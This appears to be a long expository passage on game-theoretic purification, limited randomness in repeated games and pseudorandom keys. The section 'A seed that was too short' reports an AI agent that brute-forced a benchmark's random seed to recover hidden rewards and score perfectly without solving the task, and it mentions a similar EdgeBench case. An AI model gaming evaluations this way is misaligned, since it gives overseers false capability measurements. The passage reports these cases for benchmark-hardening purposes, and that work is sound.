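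No single value of an atomless signal has positive probability, so m is zero and the player can match every target exactly. Purification theorems usually assume atomless signals because the theorems cover all games at once. A particular game may need much less, as in matching pennies, where one secret fair bit is enough.

### What opponents must not know

The matcher may know the evader's rule, the cut-off and the distribution of w. Only w itself must stay hidden until the matcher has moved. If w is revealed earlier, the matcher's average payoff doubles from 0.75 to 1.50, as it did when the matcher knew the evader's taste.

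Hiding the signal isn't enough if the opponent can see something related to it. Suppose the evader shows Head if it rained in its town yesterday, which happens on a quarter of days, and Tail otherwise. The matcher lives in the next town, where it also rains on a quarter of days. When it has rained there, the probability of rain in the evader's town is 0.7, and otherwise it is 0.1. The matcher doesn't know the evader's weather, but it can show Head after rain in its own town and Tail after a dry day. It then earns 2.1 on average after rain and 0.9 after a dry day, or 1.2 overall. The related signal gives the matcher 60 per cent of what it would gain from seeing the evader's signal.

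With several opponents, the signal must be independent of their combined information. Suppose players A and B each privately hold a fair bit, and a third player shows Head if the bits match and Tail if they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the third player's choice. But suppose A and B win if their moves match when the third player shows Head, or differ when the third player shows Tail. They can then win every round without communicating if each plays their own bit.

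The players must also agree on the probabilities, which is why Aumann required the events to be objective. Suppose the evader believes that it rains on a quarter of days, but the matcher believes that it rains on a third. The matcher expects 1 from Head and 2/3 from Tail, so it always shows Head. An evader who realises this does best by always showing Tail, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

### When the signal also affects payoffs

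Private information often affects the payoff of the player who has it, so a player may have no irrelevant secret to use as a coin. A rule based on information that does affect the payoff can produce the right frequencies of actions but the wrong expected payoff. Khan, Rath and Sun (2006) show this with a one-person example in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*. The player sees a number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and chooses L or R. R always pays 0. L pays 1 if t is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A player who tosses a fair coin regardless of t earns 1/4 on average. A player who chooses R when t is below 1/2 and L otherwise also takes each action half the time, but earns nothing.

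Another deterministic rule matches both the frequencies and the payoff. The player can choose L when t is below 1/4 or between 1/2 and 3/4, and R otherwise. The player then takes each action half the time, and L pays off in a quarter of all cases.

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that such a rule always exists when there are finitely many actions and finitely many quantities to preserve. In their theorem, fᵢ(t) is the probability with which the original strategy takes action i after signal t, and μ₁, …, μₘ are atomless measures. The theorem provides functions fᵢ*(t) that equal 1 for one action at each t and 0 for the rest, such that

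∫ fᵢ dμₖ = ∫ fᵢ* dμₖ for every action i and every measure μₖ.

One measure can record how often the player takes each action, and others can weight the signals by an action's payoff. The proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. If two sets of signals each give a list of totals under atomless measures, then some third set gives the average of the two lists. A player can therefore divide the signals suitably among the actions instead of randomizing at each signal. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz used the result to remove randomness from statistical decision procedures and from two-person zero-sum games.

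In *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, Radner and Rosenthal (1982) applied the idea to games with private information. They proved that a game with finitely many players and moves has a pure-strategy equilibrium if each player's private signal is atomless and independent of the other players' signals and payoffs. The signal may affect the payoff of the player who sees it, and the effect need not be small. As in Harsanyi's theorem, players act deterministically on private information, but here the information is part of the original game, so the payoffs don't have to be disturbed to create it.

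Milgrom and Weber (1985) relaxed the independence condition. They let players' types depend on a common state with finitely many values, as long as the types are atomless and independent given the state. A rule for choosing actions from types must then produce the right frequencies in every state. Suppose two firms play a game like matching pennies in a market that is either weak or strong. One firm's signal t is uniform between 0 and 1 if the market is weak, but has density 2t if the market is strong. If the firm plays Head when t is below 1/2, it plays Head half the time in a weak market but only a quarter of the time in a strong one. A rival who can tell that the market is strong will exploit this. If the firm instead plays Head when t is between 1/4 and 3/4, it plays Head half the time in both markets.

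Milgrom and Weber attributed part of their argument to Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, but Khan and colleagues found that the earlier paper doesn't contain it. The missing claim was that the deterministic rule can be chosen so that, at almost every signal, it uses an action the mixed strategy might have taken at that signal. Khan and colleagues proved this and used it to strengthen the theorem. In Milgrom and Weber's setting, every set of mixed strategies has a deterministic counterpart with the same frequencies and expected payoffs. If one player deviates, the payoffs are the same whether the others use their mixed strategies or their deterministic rules.

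These results require limits on how one player's payoff can depend on another's information. Greinecker and Podczeck (2015), in *Purification and roulette wheels*, removed those limits by assuming that each player has private information equivalent to uncountably many independent coin tosses. Payoffs, and any countable list of numerical clues that opponents receive, can depend on only a small part of this information. The rest contains a secret that the player can use as a roulette wheel. The assumption makes the proof short, but it is demanding. Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, doubt that real players receive so many signals, and note that the signals used in most applied work, such as a real number, never satisfy the assumption. Greinecker and Podczeck also suspected that it was too generous, and recommended looking for pure equilibria in games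 with simpler private information.

### Matching pennies with related signals

Radner and Rosenthal's counterexample shows why exact purification needs independence. Two players play matching pennies. Player 1 sees a number x₁ and player 2 sees a number x₂, neither of which affects any payoff. The pair is uniformly distributed over the triangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Each number has an atomless distribution, and each player remains uncertain about the other's number. But the numbers are dependent, since player 2, after seeing x₂, knows that x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and x₂.

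The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whatever rule player 1 follows, player 2 can get an expected payoff of at least zero after every signal, because Head and Tail have opposite expected payoffs and player 2 can choose the better one. The same is true of player 1. Since the two payoffs sum to zero, each player's expected payoff in equilibrium must be exactly zero. For almost every x₂, player 2 must therefore find Head and Tail equally likely, so player 1 must show Head on exactly half the interval from 0 to x₂.

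If this holds for every x₂, player 1 must show Head on exactly half of any interval between two points a and b, since Head covers a length of b/2 below b and a/2 below a. No deterministic rule can do this. If player 1 switches faces only finitely many times, it shows the same face throughout the interval before the first switch, so player 2 knows that face for certain when x₂ falls there. More complicated rules fail because of Lebesgue's density theorem, which implies that any set of positive length fills almost all of some short interval.

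The players can still come as close as they like. Let player 1 divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal slices and alternate between Head and Tail from one slice to the next. For any x₂, the total lengths assigned to Head and Tail below x₂ differ by at most 1/n. Call this difference D. Player 2 can expect to win D/x₂ by showing the right face, so small values of x₂ are the most useful. But x₂ has density 2x₂, so small values are also rare. Player 2's average gain is

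∫ 2x₂ · (D/x₂) dx₂ = 2 ∫ D dx₂ = 1/n.

The last step holds because D rises from 0 to 1/n on one slice and falls back to 0 on the next, so it averages 1/(2n). With ten slices, an opponent who knows the rule wins 0.1 units a round. With a hundred, the opponent wins 0.01 units a round, and x₂ lies in the first slice, which reveals player 1's face for certain, only once in 10,000 rounds.

If player 2 divides its own interval in the same way, player 1 can also win at most 1/n on average. Neither player can then gain more than 2/n by changing strategy, so the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium. The equilibrium would be exact only if n could be infinite.

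If x₁ and x₂ were independent, two slices would be enough. Player 1 could show Head when x₁ is below 1/2 and Tail when it is above, and player 2 could not use x₂ to predict which one player 1 shows.

### Approximate purification

Aumann, Katznelson, Radner, Rosenthal and Weiss generalized this kind of construction in *Approximate purification of mixed strategies* (1983). They showed that, under fairly weak conditions on the players' information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that barely changes anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the other players use. The players' signals don't have to be independent. In *On the purification of mixed strategies* (2018), Yu, Hosoya and Maruyama gave a rigorous proof of the result and reworked the original examples in which exact purification fails.

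The main condition is that the distribution of the player's signal must be atomless even given all the other players' signals. The triangle example meets this condition because, given x₂, x₁ could still be anything between 0 and x₂. The condition fails if both players see the same number, as two AI agents with the same default prompt might. The number's distribution is atomless to an outsider, but the opponent knows the number exactly, so no rule based on it can keep the player's action hidden from the opponent.

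Hosoya and Yu's proof shows why the condition is enough. It starts with a strategy that should choose between several actions with fixed probabilities. It divides the signal into many thin slices and, for each slice, draws one action at random with those probabilities. A full set of draws gives a deterministic rule. For an opponent with a given signal, the average of these rules has the right probabilities, and the expected squared error of a single rule is at most the probability of the most likely slice, which approaches zero as the slices get thinner. At least one rule must do no worse than average, and the player can adopt that rule permanently. The player doesn't need to randomize when it acts, because the proof uses randomness only to show that a good rule exists.

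If the aim is only to approximate an equilibrium, it is enough for the signal to be atomless given each opponent's information separately, even if their combined information would reveal it. This weaker condition works because an equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. It doesn't protect a player against opponents who coordinate, like A and B in the earlier example.

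Approximation also helps when there are infinitely many possible actions, such as all the prices a firm might charge. If the signals affect payoffs, such a game may have no exact pure equilibrium, even when the signals are atomless and independent. Hosoya and Yu showed that when the set of actions is compact, mixed strategies still have approximate pure versions that use only finitely many actions.

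### Bluffing in poker

In poker, private information strongly affects payoffs but can still replace a coin. John von Neumann analysed simplified forms of the game in which a hand is a number between 0 and 1, and Richard Bellman and David Blackwell studied related bluffing games in 1949. In one version, two players each put one unit into the pot and receive a hand drawn independently and uniformly from that range. Player 1 can check or bet one more unit. After a check, the higher hand wins the pot. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose its first unit, or call by adding another unit, in which case the higher hand wins the pot.

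In equilibrium, player 1 bets with hands below 0.1 or above 0.7 and checks with hands in between. Player 2 calls a bet with hands above 0.4. Both strategies are pure, since each player's hand determines that player's action.

Player 1 bets with the best three-tenths of hands, those above 0.7, and bluffs with the worst tenth, those below 0.1, so a quarter of its bets are bluffs. If player 2 calls with a hand between 0.1 and 0.7, it beats the bluffs and loses to the strong hands, so it wins exactly a quarter of the time. Player 2 loses one unit by folding and wins or loses two by calling, so at that rate calling does exactly as well as folding. Player 2 knows player 1's rule but can't exploit it without knowing player 1's hand, because the bet is the same in either case.

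Player 1 has a reason to follow its rule, unlike an evader with a roulette wheel. With any hand x below 0.4, betting has an expected payoff of −0.8, because player 2 folds 40 per cent of the time, which wins player 1 one unit, and player 1 loses two units otherwise. Checking has an expected payoff of 2x − 1, which is −1 for the worst possible hand and −0.8 for a hand of 0.1. Player 1 therefore strictly prefers to bluff below 0.1 and to check just above it. The weakest hands make the best bluffs because they are the least likely to win after a check. Player 1 is indifferent only at 0.1 and 0.7.

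| Player 1's hand | Expected payoff from betting | Expected payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.05 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.10 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.30 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.50 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

This strategy earns player 1 an average of 0.1 units a game. Without the bluffs, player 1 couldn't profit from its strong hands against an opponent who knew its rule. If it bet only with hands above 0.7, player 2 would fold every hand below 0.775, and player 1 would lose about 0.01 units a game on average, whereas never betting would earn zero.

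Player 2 is more like the evader with a wheel. With any hand between 0.1 and 0.7, it does equally well by calling or folding, so it has no strict incentive to put its cut-off at 0.4. But it can't call with just any half of these hands. If it called with hands between 0.1 and 0.4 and folded those between 0.4 and 0.7, player 1 could profitably bet with a hand of 0.5, earning 0.4 on average instead of the zero it would get by checking.

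The poker example also depends on hands being independent and atomless. When hands come from a single deck, players can infer something about an opponent's cards from their own. And if there are only a few possible hands, there may be no cutoff between them that gives the required share of bluffs. In Harold Kuhn's three-card poker, which has one betting round, the second player must bluff with the lowest card exactly a third of the time after the first player checks. The card alone can't determine when to bluff, so the player needs a coin or another secret.

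## How much protection a secret gives in one round and over many

A secret can replace a coin flip only while opponents can't guess the action it produces. The loss from being guessed is easy to calculate in matching pennies, both for a single round and for a long series in which the agent keeps using the same secret.

### The value of a guess

An agent plays one round of matching pennies for one unit, and its opponent guesses the agent's face correctly with probability g. The opponent wins a unit with probability g and loses one with probability 1 − g, so its expected gain is

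g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1.

An opponent with no useful information has g = 1/2 and gains nothing. One who is right three times out of four gains half a unit a round, and one who is always right gains the full unit.

To find g, take each piece of information y that the opponent might have, find the agent's most likely action given y, and average:

g = Σ P(y) × (probability of the most likely action given y).

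If the opponent knows nothing about the secret but the agent's rule produces Head 60 per cent of the time, the opponent's probability of guessing right, g, is 0.6 and it gains 0.2, as it would against a coin with the same bias. Leaks also raise g. If the opponent learns the secret in one game out of ten and nothing in the other nine, it guesses right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and gains 0.1 on average.

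A bias and a leak together may help the opponent no more than the worse of the two would alone. Suppose the rule produces Head 60 per cent of the time and the opponent has a clue that is right 75 per cent of the time, whichever face the agent shows. The opponent does best to follow the clue, so g is 0.75 and the bias makes no difference. If the clue is right only 55 per cent of the time, the opponent does better to guess Head every time. The clue still carries some information, but it is no use in a single round because it never changes the opponent's guess. Several weak clues can be useful together. If the action is unbiased, the majority of three independent clues, each right 60 per cent of the time, is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

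The protection a secret gives depends on how much the opponent learns about the action, which may be very different from how much it learns about the secret. Suppose a secret consists of ten random bits. If the agent shows Head whenever the first bit is 1, an opponent who learns that bit can predict the action perfectly while knowing almost nothing else about the secret. If the agent instead shows Head whenever the number of 1s is even, an opponent who knows any nine of the bits can still only guess the action.

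Basing the choice on whether the number of 1s among k bits is even also reduces the damage from a leak that affects every bit. If the opponent has an independent clue to each bit that is right 75 per cent of the time, it gains 0.5 against an agent that uses one bit, but only 0.5ᵏ against an agent that uses k bits in this way, or about 0.03 with five bits.

### Whose uncertainty counts

These calculations use probabilities conditional on everything the opponent knows. In Harsanyi's model, each player knows only the overall distribution of the others' types, so these probabilities match the frequencies in the population. In practice they can differ. Half of all principals might prefer Head, while nine-tenths of those in a particular trade do. If an agent acts on the preference of a principal in that trade, its choice looks like a fair coin flip to an opponent who has never heard of the principal.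 An opponent who knows the trade gains 0.8 units a round, though no fact about the principal would help against an agent that actually flipped a coin.

How uncertain the opponent feels does not matter either. If the agent shows each face half the time given what the opponent has seen, the opponent wins only half the rounds, even if convinced that the agent will show Head.

Players may not know the distribution of types. Economists call this ambiguity, as when a player draws a ball from an urn without knowing how many balls of each colour it holds. In an Ellsberg equilibrium, named after Daniel Ellsberg's work on such urns, players can randomize with ambiguous devices as well as ordinary coins. They are averse to ambiguity and judge each strategy by its expected payoff under the least favourable probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem has a counterpart for games with two players and two actions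 each. Any Ellsberg equilibrium of such a game is the limit of equilibria in disturbed games where the distribution of payoff shocks is ambiguous.

Ambiguity can protect an agent whose frequencies are slightly wrong, at least for a while. Suppose the opponent knows only that between 40 and 60 per cent of types show Head. Always guessing the same side, whether Head or Tail, might lose 0.2 units a round, while tossing a coin guarantees zero. An ambiguity-averse opponent therefore tosses a coin, and the agent loses nothing even if the true figure is 60 per cent.

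This protection depends on the opponent being cautious and having little experience. An opponent who met 100 types from the same population would usually see Head between 55 and 65 times, and could then start guessing Head. If the possible range for the share of Head were 50 to 70 per cent, even a cautious opponent could guess Head from the start, because that would never lose on average and might gain 0.4.

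### One secret used many times

An agent that uses the same secret in every round gives its opponent more information. Suppose the secret is one of K values, chosen once before play begins. The opponent knows the agent's rule and can work out what the agent would do next under each value, but it doesn't know which value is the true one.

In each round, the opponent predicts the face that the agent would show under most of the values still on the opponent's list. If the values divide equally, it predicts either face. After seeing what the agent shows, it crosses off every value that would have led to the other face.

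Whenever the opponent's prediction is wrong, at least half the values on the list pointed to the wrong face, so it crosses off at least half of them. After m errors, at most K/2ᵐ values remain. The true value always stays on the list, so K/2ᵐ can't fall below 1. Therefore

m ≤ log₂ K.

With 1,024 possible secrets, the opponent makes at most ten errors however long the game lasts. Over 100 rounds, it therefore wins at least 90, for a net gain of at least 80 units. The table gives the same calculation for other secrets over 1,000 rounds.

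| Possible secrets | Bits (log₂ K) | Most rounds the agent can win | Opponent's smallest net gain in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 998 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 980 |
| 200,000 | 17.6 | 17 | 966 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 19 | 962 |
| 2¹²⁸ | 128 | 128 | 744 |

A more complicated rule doesn't change the bound, because the opponent only has to evaluate the rule on what has actually happened. The agent can choose when to use its secret, but ten bits can't produce more than ten errors. If ten of the 100 rounds have higher stakes, it can save its ten bits for those and play predictably in the rest.

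Keeping the rule hidden adds limited protection, because the rule then becomes part of the secret. An opponent who can narrow the rule down to 1,000 candidates combines each candidate with each possible secret, which adds about ten errors to the bound. The argument fails only if the true rule isn't on the opponent's list. An opponent with no list would have to infer the agent's behaviour from the record of play. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that language-model agents that learn in this way eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in many infinitely repeated games. However, the proof excludes games with no equilibrium in pure strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

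The possible values of a secret are rarely equally likely, and an opponent who knows their probabilities can do better by weighting each value on its list by its probability. Each error then removes at least half the remaining weight, so if the true secret has probability r, the opponent makes at most log₂(1/r) errors. A private instruction of 500 characters, written with 100 symbols, has 100⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so the simple bound allows 3,321 errors. But if one principal in eight would have written the same instruction, r is 1/8 and the opponent makes at most three errors.

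### Counting randomness in bits

The halving bound holds for every possible secret, but the opponent does better on average. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, found that if a player has only n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, an opponent using the majority method earns at least γ a round on average. With ten bits and 100 rounds, γ is 0.9, so the opponent can expect at least 90 units in total, compared with the 80 that halving guarantees.

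Their proof keeps a running score, equal to the opponent's winnings so far minus log₂ of the number of secrets still on its list. When a fraction p of the secrets point to the majority face, the opponent expects to win 2p − 1 in that round. The logarithm falls on average by

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability p. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. For any p between 1/2 and 1, H(p) is at least 2(1 − p), so the score rises by at least (2p − 1) + 2(1 − p) = 1 a round on average. The score starts at −log₂ K and never exceeds the opponent's winnings, so after n rounds the opponent can expect to have won at least n − log₂ K.

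No opponent can be sure of more than this, because the agent can use its ten bits as coin tosses in the first ten rounds. The opponent then wins half of those rounds on average, and wins every later round because the agent has no secret left.

A pair of strategies is a γ-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than γ a round by changing strategy. Budinich and Fortnow also showed that matching pennies repeated for n rounds has a γ-equilibrium exactly when both players have n(1 − γ) random bits. An exact equilibrium requires one fresh bit for every round.

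If the players care less about later rounds, a finite supply of bits can be nearly enough for an endless game. Suppose each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. An agent with 917 fair tosses is completely predictable from round 918 onwards, but by Budinich and Fortnow's formula an opponent could win less than 0.01 units in total from those later rounds.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended these results to all two-player zero-sum games. If a player needs β bits of entropy to play any equilibrium of a single round, it needs at least nβ bits to play any equilibrium of n rounds. Rock-paper-scissors requires log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits per round, so 100 rounds require about 158 bits. A player whose entropy falls short of the requirement by a fixed fraction loses at least a fixed amount per round to an opponent who knows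 its strategy, however many rounds they play.

Players may not need fresh randomness each round when they also have something to gain from each other. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, matching pennies has two extra actions, Cooperate and Punish. Both players get 3 if they cooperate, and a player who cheats gets 6 for that round. They can cooperate in every round but the last, when each tosses a coin. If either cheats, the other punishes for the rest of the game, and the cheat then gets at most −3 a round. A cheat gains 3 and loses at least as much later, so neither player benefits from cheating. Each player needs only one coin toss, however many rounds the game lasts.

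In another of their examples, the column player has an action that pays 0 whatever the row player does. The column player also gets 0 in every equilibrium, although each equilibrium requires a random bit per round. An agent in this position that runs out of secrets can therefore take the safe action and still get its equilibrium payoff.

### Spending a limited supply

In matching pennies, an agent with half a bit of randomness per round does better to save it for some of the rounds than to spread it evenly. A coin with an entropy of half a bit lands on its more likely side about 89 per cent of the time, so an agent that tosses one every round loses 0.78 units a round. An agent that tosses a fair coin in half the rounds and plays predictably in the others uses the same entropy but loses an average of only 0.5 units a round.

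Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, introduced strategic entropy, an entropy measure for strategies in repeated games, and used it to study players with limited memory and players that are finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of internal states). The number of states limits how many different machines there are, and therefore how much an opponent may need to learn. In matching pennies, each state of such a machine fixes a face to show and a next state for each face the opponent might show. There are at most 200¹⁰ machines with ten states, so specifying one takes about 76 bits. An agent that secretly picks one of these machines and keeps to it can therefore win at most 76 rounds against the majority method.

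In a later paper, *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, Neyman and Okada (2000) gave a general formula. Let U(γ) be the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee in one round using a mixed strategy with at most γ bits of entropy. Let cav U be the smallest concave function that is never below U. On a graph, cav U bridges any dips in U with straight lines. If a player may use about γ bits a round in a long zero-sum game, the average payoff it can guarantee approaches

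(cav U)(γ).

The straight segments of cav U correspond to dividing the rounds between two ways of playing. In matching pennies, U(1/2) is −0.78, but cav U is the line γ − 1 between γ = 0 and γ = 1, so (cav U)(1/2) is −0.5.

An agent may have no control over how its randomness arrives. Its only source of chance might be something like one private toss of the 89 per cent coin each round. Gossner and Vieille (2002) studied such a player in *How to play with a biased coin?*. The player uses pure strategies that depend on a sequence of private observations. If the observations are independent and identically distributed with entropy h, the player can guarantee (cav U)(h) in the long run, as if it could distribute the entropy freely. With the 89 per cent coin, it can bring its loss close to 0.5 a round by playing predictably while it collects observations, then combining a long run of them into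 a smaller number of almost fair tosses to use later. This works because the opponent hasn't seen the observations.

*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) extends the result to private information that partly leaks. In each round, the agent privately observes X and the opponent observes a related clue Y. The agent can guarantee the same function as before, but evaluated at the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the average uncertainty about X after seeing Y. For example, an agent might receive one fair private bit a round while the opponent's clue about that bit is right 89 per cent of the time. If the agent plays each bit as it arrives, it loses 0.78 units a round. But half a bit of uncertainty remains in each bit after the leak, so the agent can again limit its loss to about 0.5 by combining its bits well.

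### Acting on a secret reveals it

The secrets considered so far are useful only because they make a player unpredictable. Private information may also tell a player which action has the highest payoff, and the player must then choose between using the information and keeping it secret. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this problem in the 1960s for zero-sum games repeated many times.

One standard example has two states, A and B. Chance picks one with equal probability before the first round, and it stays the same throughout. Only player 1 learns the state. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. Player 2 sees player 1's moves but doesn't learn the payoffs until the game is over. The table shows how much player 2 pays player 1.

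| | State A: Left | State A: Right | State B: Left | State B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, player 1 should choose Top in state A and Bottom in state B, which earns 1/2 on average because player 2 can't tell which column is safe. But this choice reveals the state, so in later rounds player 2 chooses Right if it saw Top and Left if it saw Bottom, and player 1 earns nothing more. Over 100 rounds, player 1 earns an average total of 1/2.

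Player 1 does far better by ignoring what it knows. If it tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between Top and Bottom, player 2 learns nothing about the state. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1/4 per round, or 25 units over 100 rounds, whichever column player 2 chooses.

Aumann and Maschler found the best policy for all games of this kind. Let u(p) be the value of a single round when player 1 ignores its information and state A has probability p. In the infinitely repeated game, player 1 can guarantee an average of (cav u)(p). Here u(p) is p(1 − p), which is already concave, so player 1 should reveal nothing. If every 1 in the table were −1, player 1 should reveal everything at once, because it could avoid all losses by choosing Bottom in state A and Top in state B, and knowing the state wouldn't help player 2. In games between these extremes, partially revealing the information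 may be best.

In the example, player 1 hides the state by tossing a coin. A deterministic player with no other secret can't do this. If it ignores the state, its moves follow a pattern that player 2 can predict, and player 2 can hold its payoff to zero by choosing Right when it expects Top and Left when it expects Bottom. A deterministic player that wants to keep one secret may therefore need a second secret to base its moves on.

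In Harsanyi's model, a lasting taste stops protecting the evader just as quickly. An evader whose t never changes shows the same face in every round, so a matcher who has seen it once can copy it without learning t.

### Fresh secrets and anonymous opponents

If the agent receives a new secret before each round, independent of everything earlier, past play does not help the opponent predict the next action. The opponent faces the one-round problem each time and gains 2g − 1 a round. Harsanyi's shocks can be redrawn every round in this way, and the results on purification in the repeated prisoners' dilemma assume that they are.

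Each round's secret must be independent of the earlier ones. If an agent acts on a preference that stays the same from one round to the next 90 per cent of the time, an opponent who predicts that the last face will be repeated is right 90 per cent of the time and gains an average of 0.8 per round. Few people's preferences change faster than that. A random-number generator is more likely than anyone's tastes to supply an independent secret for each round.

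Another remedy is to change the player instead of the secret, as in the population version of matching pennies, where half the members always show Head and the rest always show Tail. This works only while the members stay anonymous, because an opponent who recognizes them needs to meet each one only once. If 20 members take turns over 100 rounds, such an opponent breaks even on average in the 20 first meetings and wins the remaining 80 rounds. Against this opponent, the whole population is equivalent to a 20-bit secret. A thousand copies of an agent with the same rule and the same secret give no more protection than one copy.

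The population must also keep to the right proportions, although its members aren't trying to. Ellison and Fudenberg (1998), in *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, examined whether learning would bring this about. In their model, members of a large population have slightly different tastes and respond to how others have played in the past. A mixed equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. They concluded that in zero-sum games, equilibria in which players use every action are stable for almost all payoffs, but that in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, such equilibria are almost always unstable if the differences in taste satisfy a condition they call balanced perturbation. Stability often depends on how tastes are distributed.

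The stability result for zero-sum games is encouraging for an agent that relies on being one of many in a population to stay unpredictable, since unpredictability matters most in those games. But stability concerns behavior near the equilibrium and in the long run, so an opponent can still profit while the population recovers from a disturbance.

### Expanding a secret key

The majority method requires the opponent to evaluate the agent's rule under every possible secret. This is easy with 1,024 secrets but impossible with 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tested a trillion secrets a second would need about ten billion billion years to test them all. The halving bound still holds for a 128-bit secret, but only an opponent with unlimited computing power could achieve it.

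Cryptographers use this gap to make a short secret last. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that expands a short random string into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Similarly, a pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, such as the round number, and returns bits that look random to anyone without the key. An agent could apply such a function to its key and the current round number, and show Head if the first bit of the result is 0. Its rule is a pure strategy because it never randomizes after receiving its key.

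Budinich and Fortnow prove that this works by turning a successful opponent into a test for randomness. Suppose an efficient opponent wins noticeably more than half the rounds against an agent that plays the output of a pseudorandom generator. Then there must be some round that it wins with probability noticeably above one half. We can test an unknown string of bits by using it as the agent's moves and checking whether the opponent wins that round. The opponent wins exactly half the time against truly random bits, so a higher success rate distinguishes the generator's output from them. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

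Generators of this kind exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if they do, players limited to efficient computation can come very close to equilibrium with far fewer random bits than rounds, for instance with a number of bits that grows only as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. The result concerns very long games and doesn't specify a safe key length for any particular game.

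If one-way functions don't exist, the protection disappears. Hubáček and colleagues proved this for almost all two-player zero-sum games, excluding those in which a player has a weakly dominant pure strategy. They used an algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum that learns to predict a process driven by a hidden state. The opponent plays safely while the algorithm learns from the agent's moves. Once the algorithm can predict the next move, the opponent plays the best response to it. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, so the average gain per round may be as small as a constant divided by the number of rounds. It was an open question whether an efficient opponent could always gain a fixed amount per round, as an opponent with unlimited computing power can.

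Budinich and Fortnow also considered a player whose secret is so short that an efficient opponent could try every possible value. The secret's length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds n, so the number of possible secrets grows like a fixed power of n. Such a secret can still protect the player if the player is allowed more computing time than the opponent, although the proof needs a further unproven assumption about which problems are hard. The player must also know in advance how much computing power the opponent can use, because a secret that is long enough against one opponent may be too short against another with a faster computer or more time.

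Even a long key has weaknesses that a fair coin does not. If the key leaks, the opponent can predict every later round, whereas seeing one coin toss doesn't help predict the next. The input to the function must also never repeat. If someone restarts the agent with the same key and it counts from round one again, it repeats the same sequence of faces, and an opponent who recorded the first game can win every round of the second. The key must also be random. A key derived from the date or a favourite phrase may be 128 bits long but have only a few thousand likely values.

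### A seed that was too short

In one AI benchmark, an opponent searched through every secret. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe an agent working on a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. The agent was supposed to design a policy that balanced trying unfamiliar arms against using the best one found so far.

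The environment's supposedly random behaviour came from a deterministic generator started with a seed. The agent wrote code that tried about 200,000 candidate seeds. For each one, it computed the data the environment would have shown in the first round and compared them with the data it had received. The true seed matched to within 10⁻¹². From the seed, the agent reconstructed the hidden reward parameters and chose the best arm in every round. It scored a perfect 1.0, while a genuine policy scored about 0.4.

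Here the environment was the deterministic player with a secret, and the agent was its opponent. Identifying one seed in a list of 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. If each round had revealed one bit, as in matching pennies, the agent would have needed about 18 rounds to identify the seed. But the first round revealed several numbers to many decimal places, enough to eliminate every wrong seed at once. The halving bound is an upper limit on the opponent's errors, and an opponent that sees more than the deterministic player's moves can make far fewer.

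Shao and colleagues constructed this case to probe the benchmark, not as evidence of how often agents do such things. The seed was also visible as a command-line setting, and another agent assumed it was 42. The search still shows that a seed of this size gives little protection, even if nobody can read it directly. A better generator wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have run it on all 200,000 seeds.

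Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source with too many possible values to enumerate. For another task, which timed a sorting program five times on the same data, they recommend fresh secret data for every trial. They also cite a case from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which an agent inferred a seed the evaluator had reused and tuned its solution to that seed.

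## Opponents who can run a copy of the agent

The agent in the bandit problem had to try about 200,000 seeds before it could predict its environment. Instead of searching, an opponent with a working copy of an agent can give the copy the input that the agent is about to receive and watch what the copy does. If the agent is deterministic and the copy contains everything the agent acts on, the agent will do the same.

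### Two kinds of simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn the other's action before choosing its own. The motivating example is AI agents whose source code other people can run. A player who runs a copy of the other chooses a best response to the action it learns. The simulated player either doesn't know that anyone has run a copy or can't react to it.

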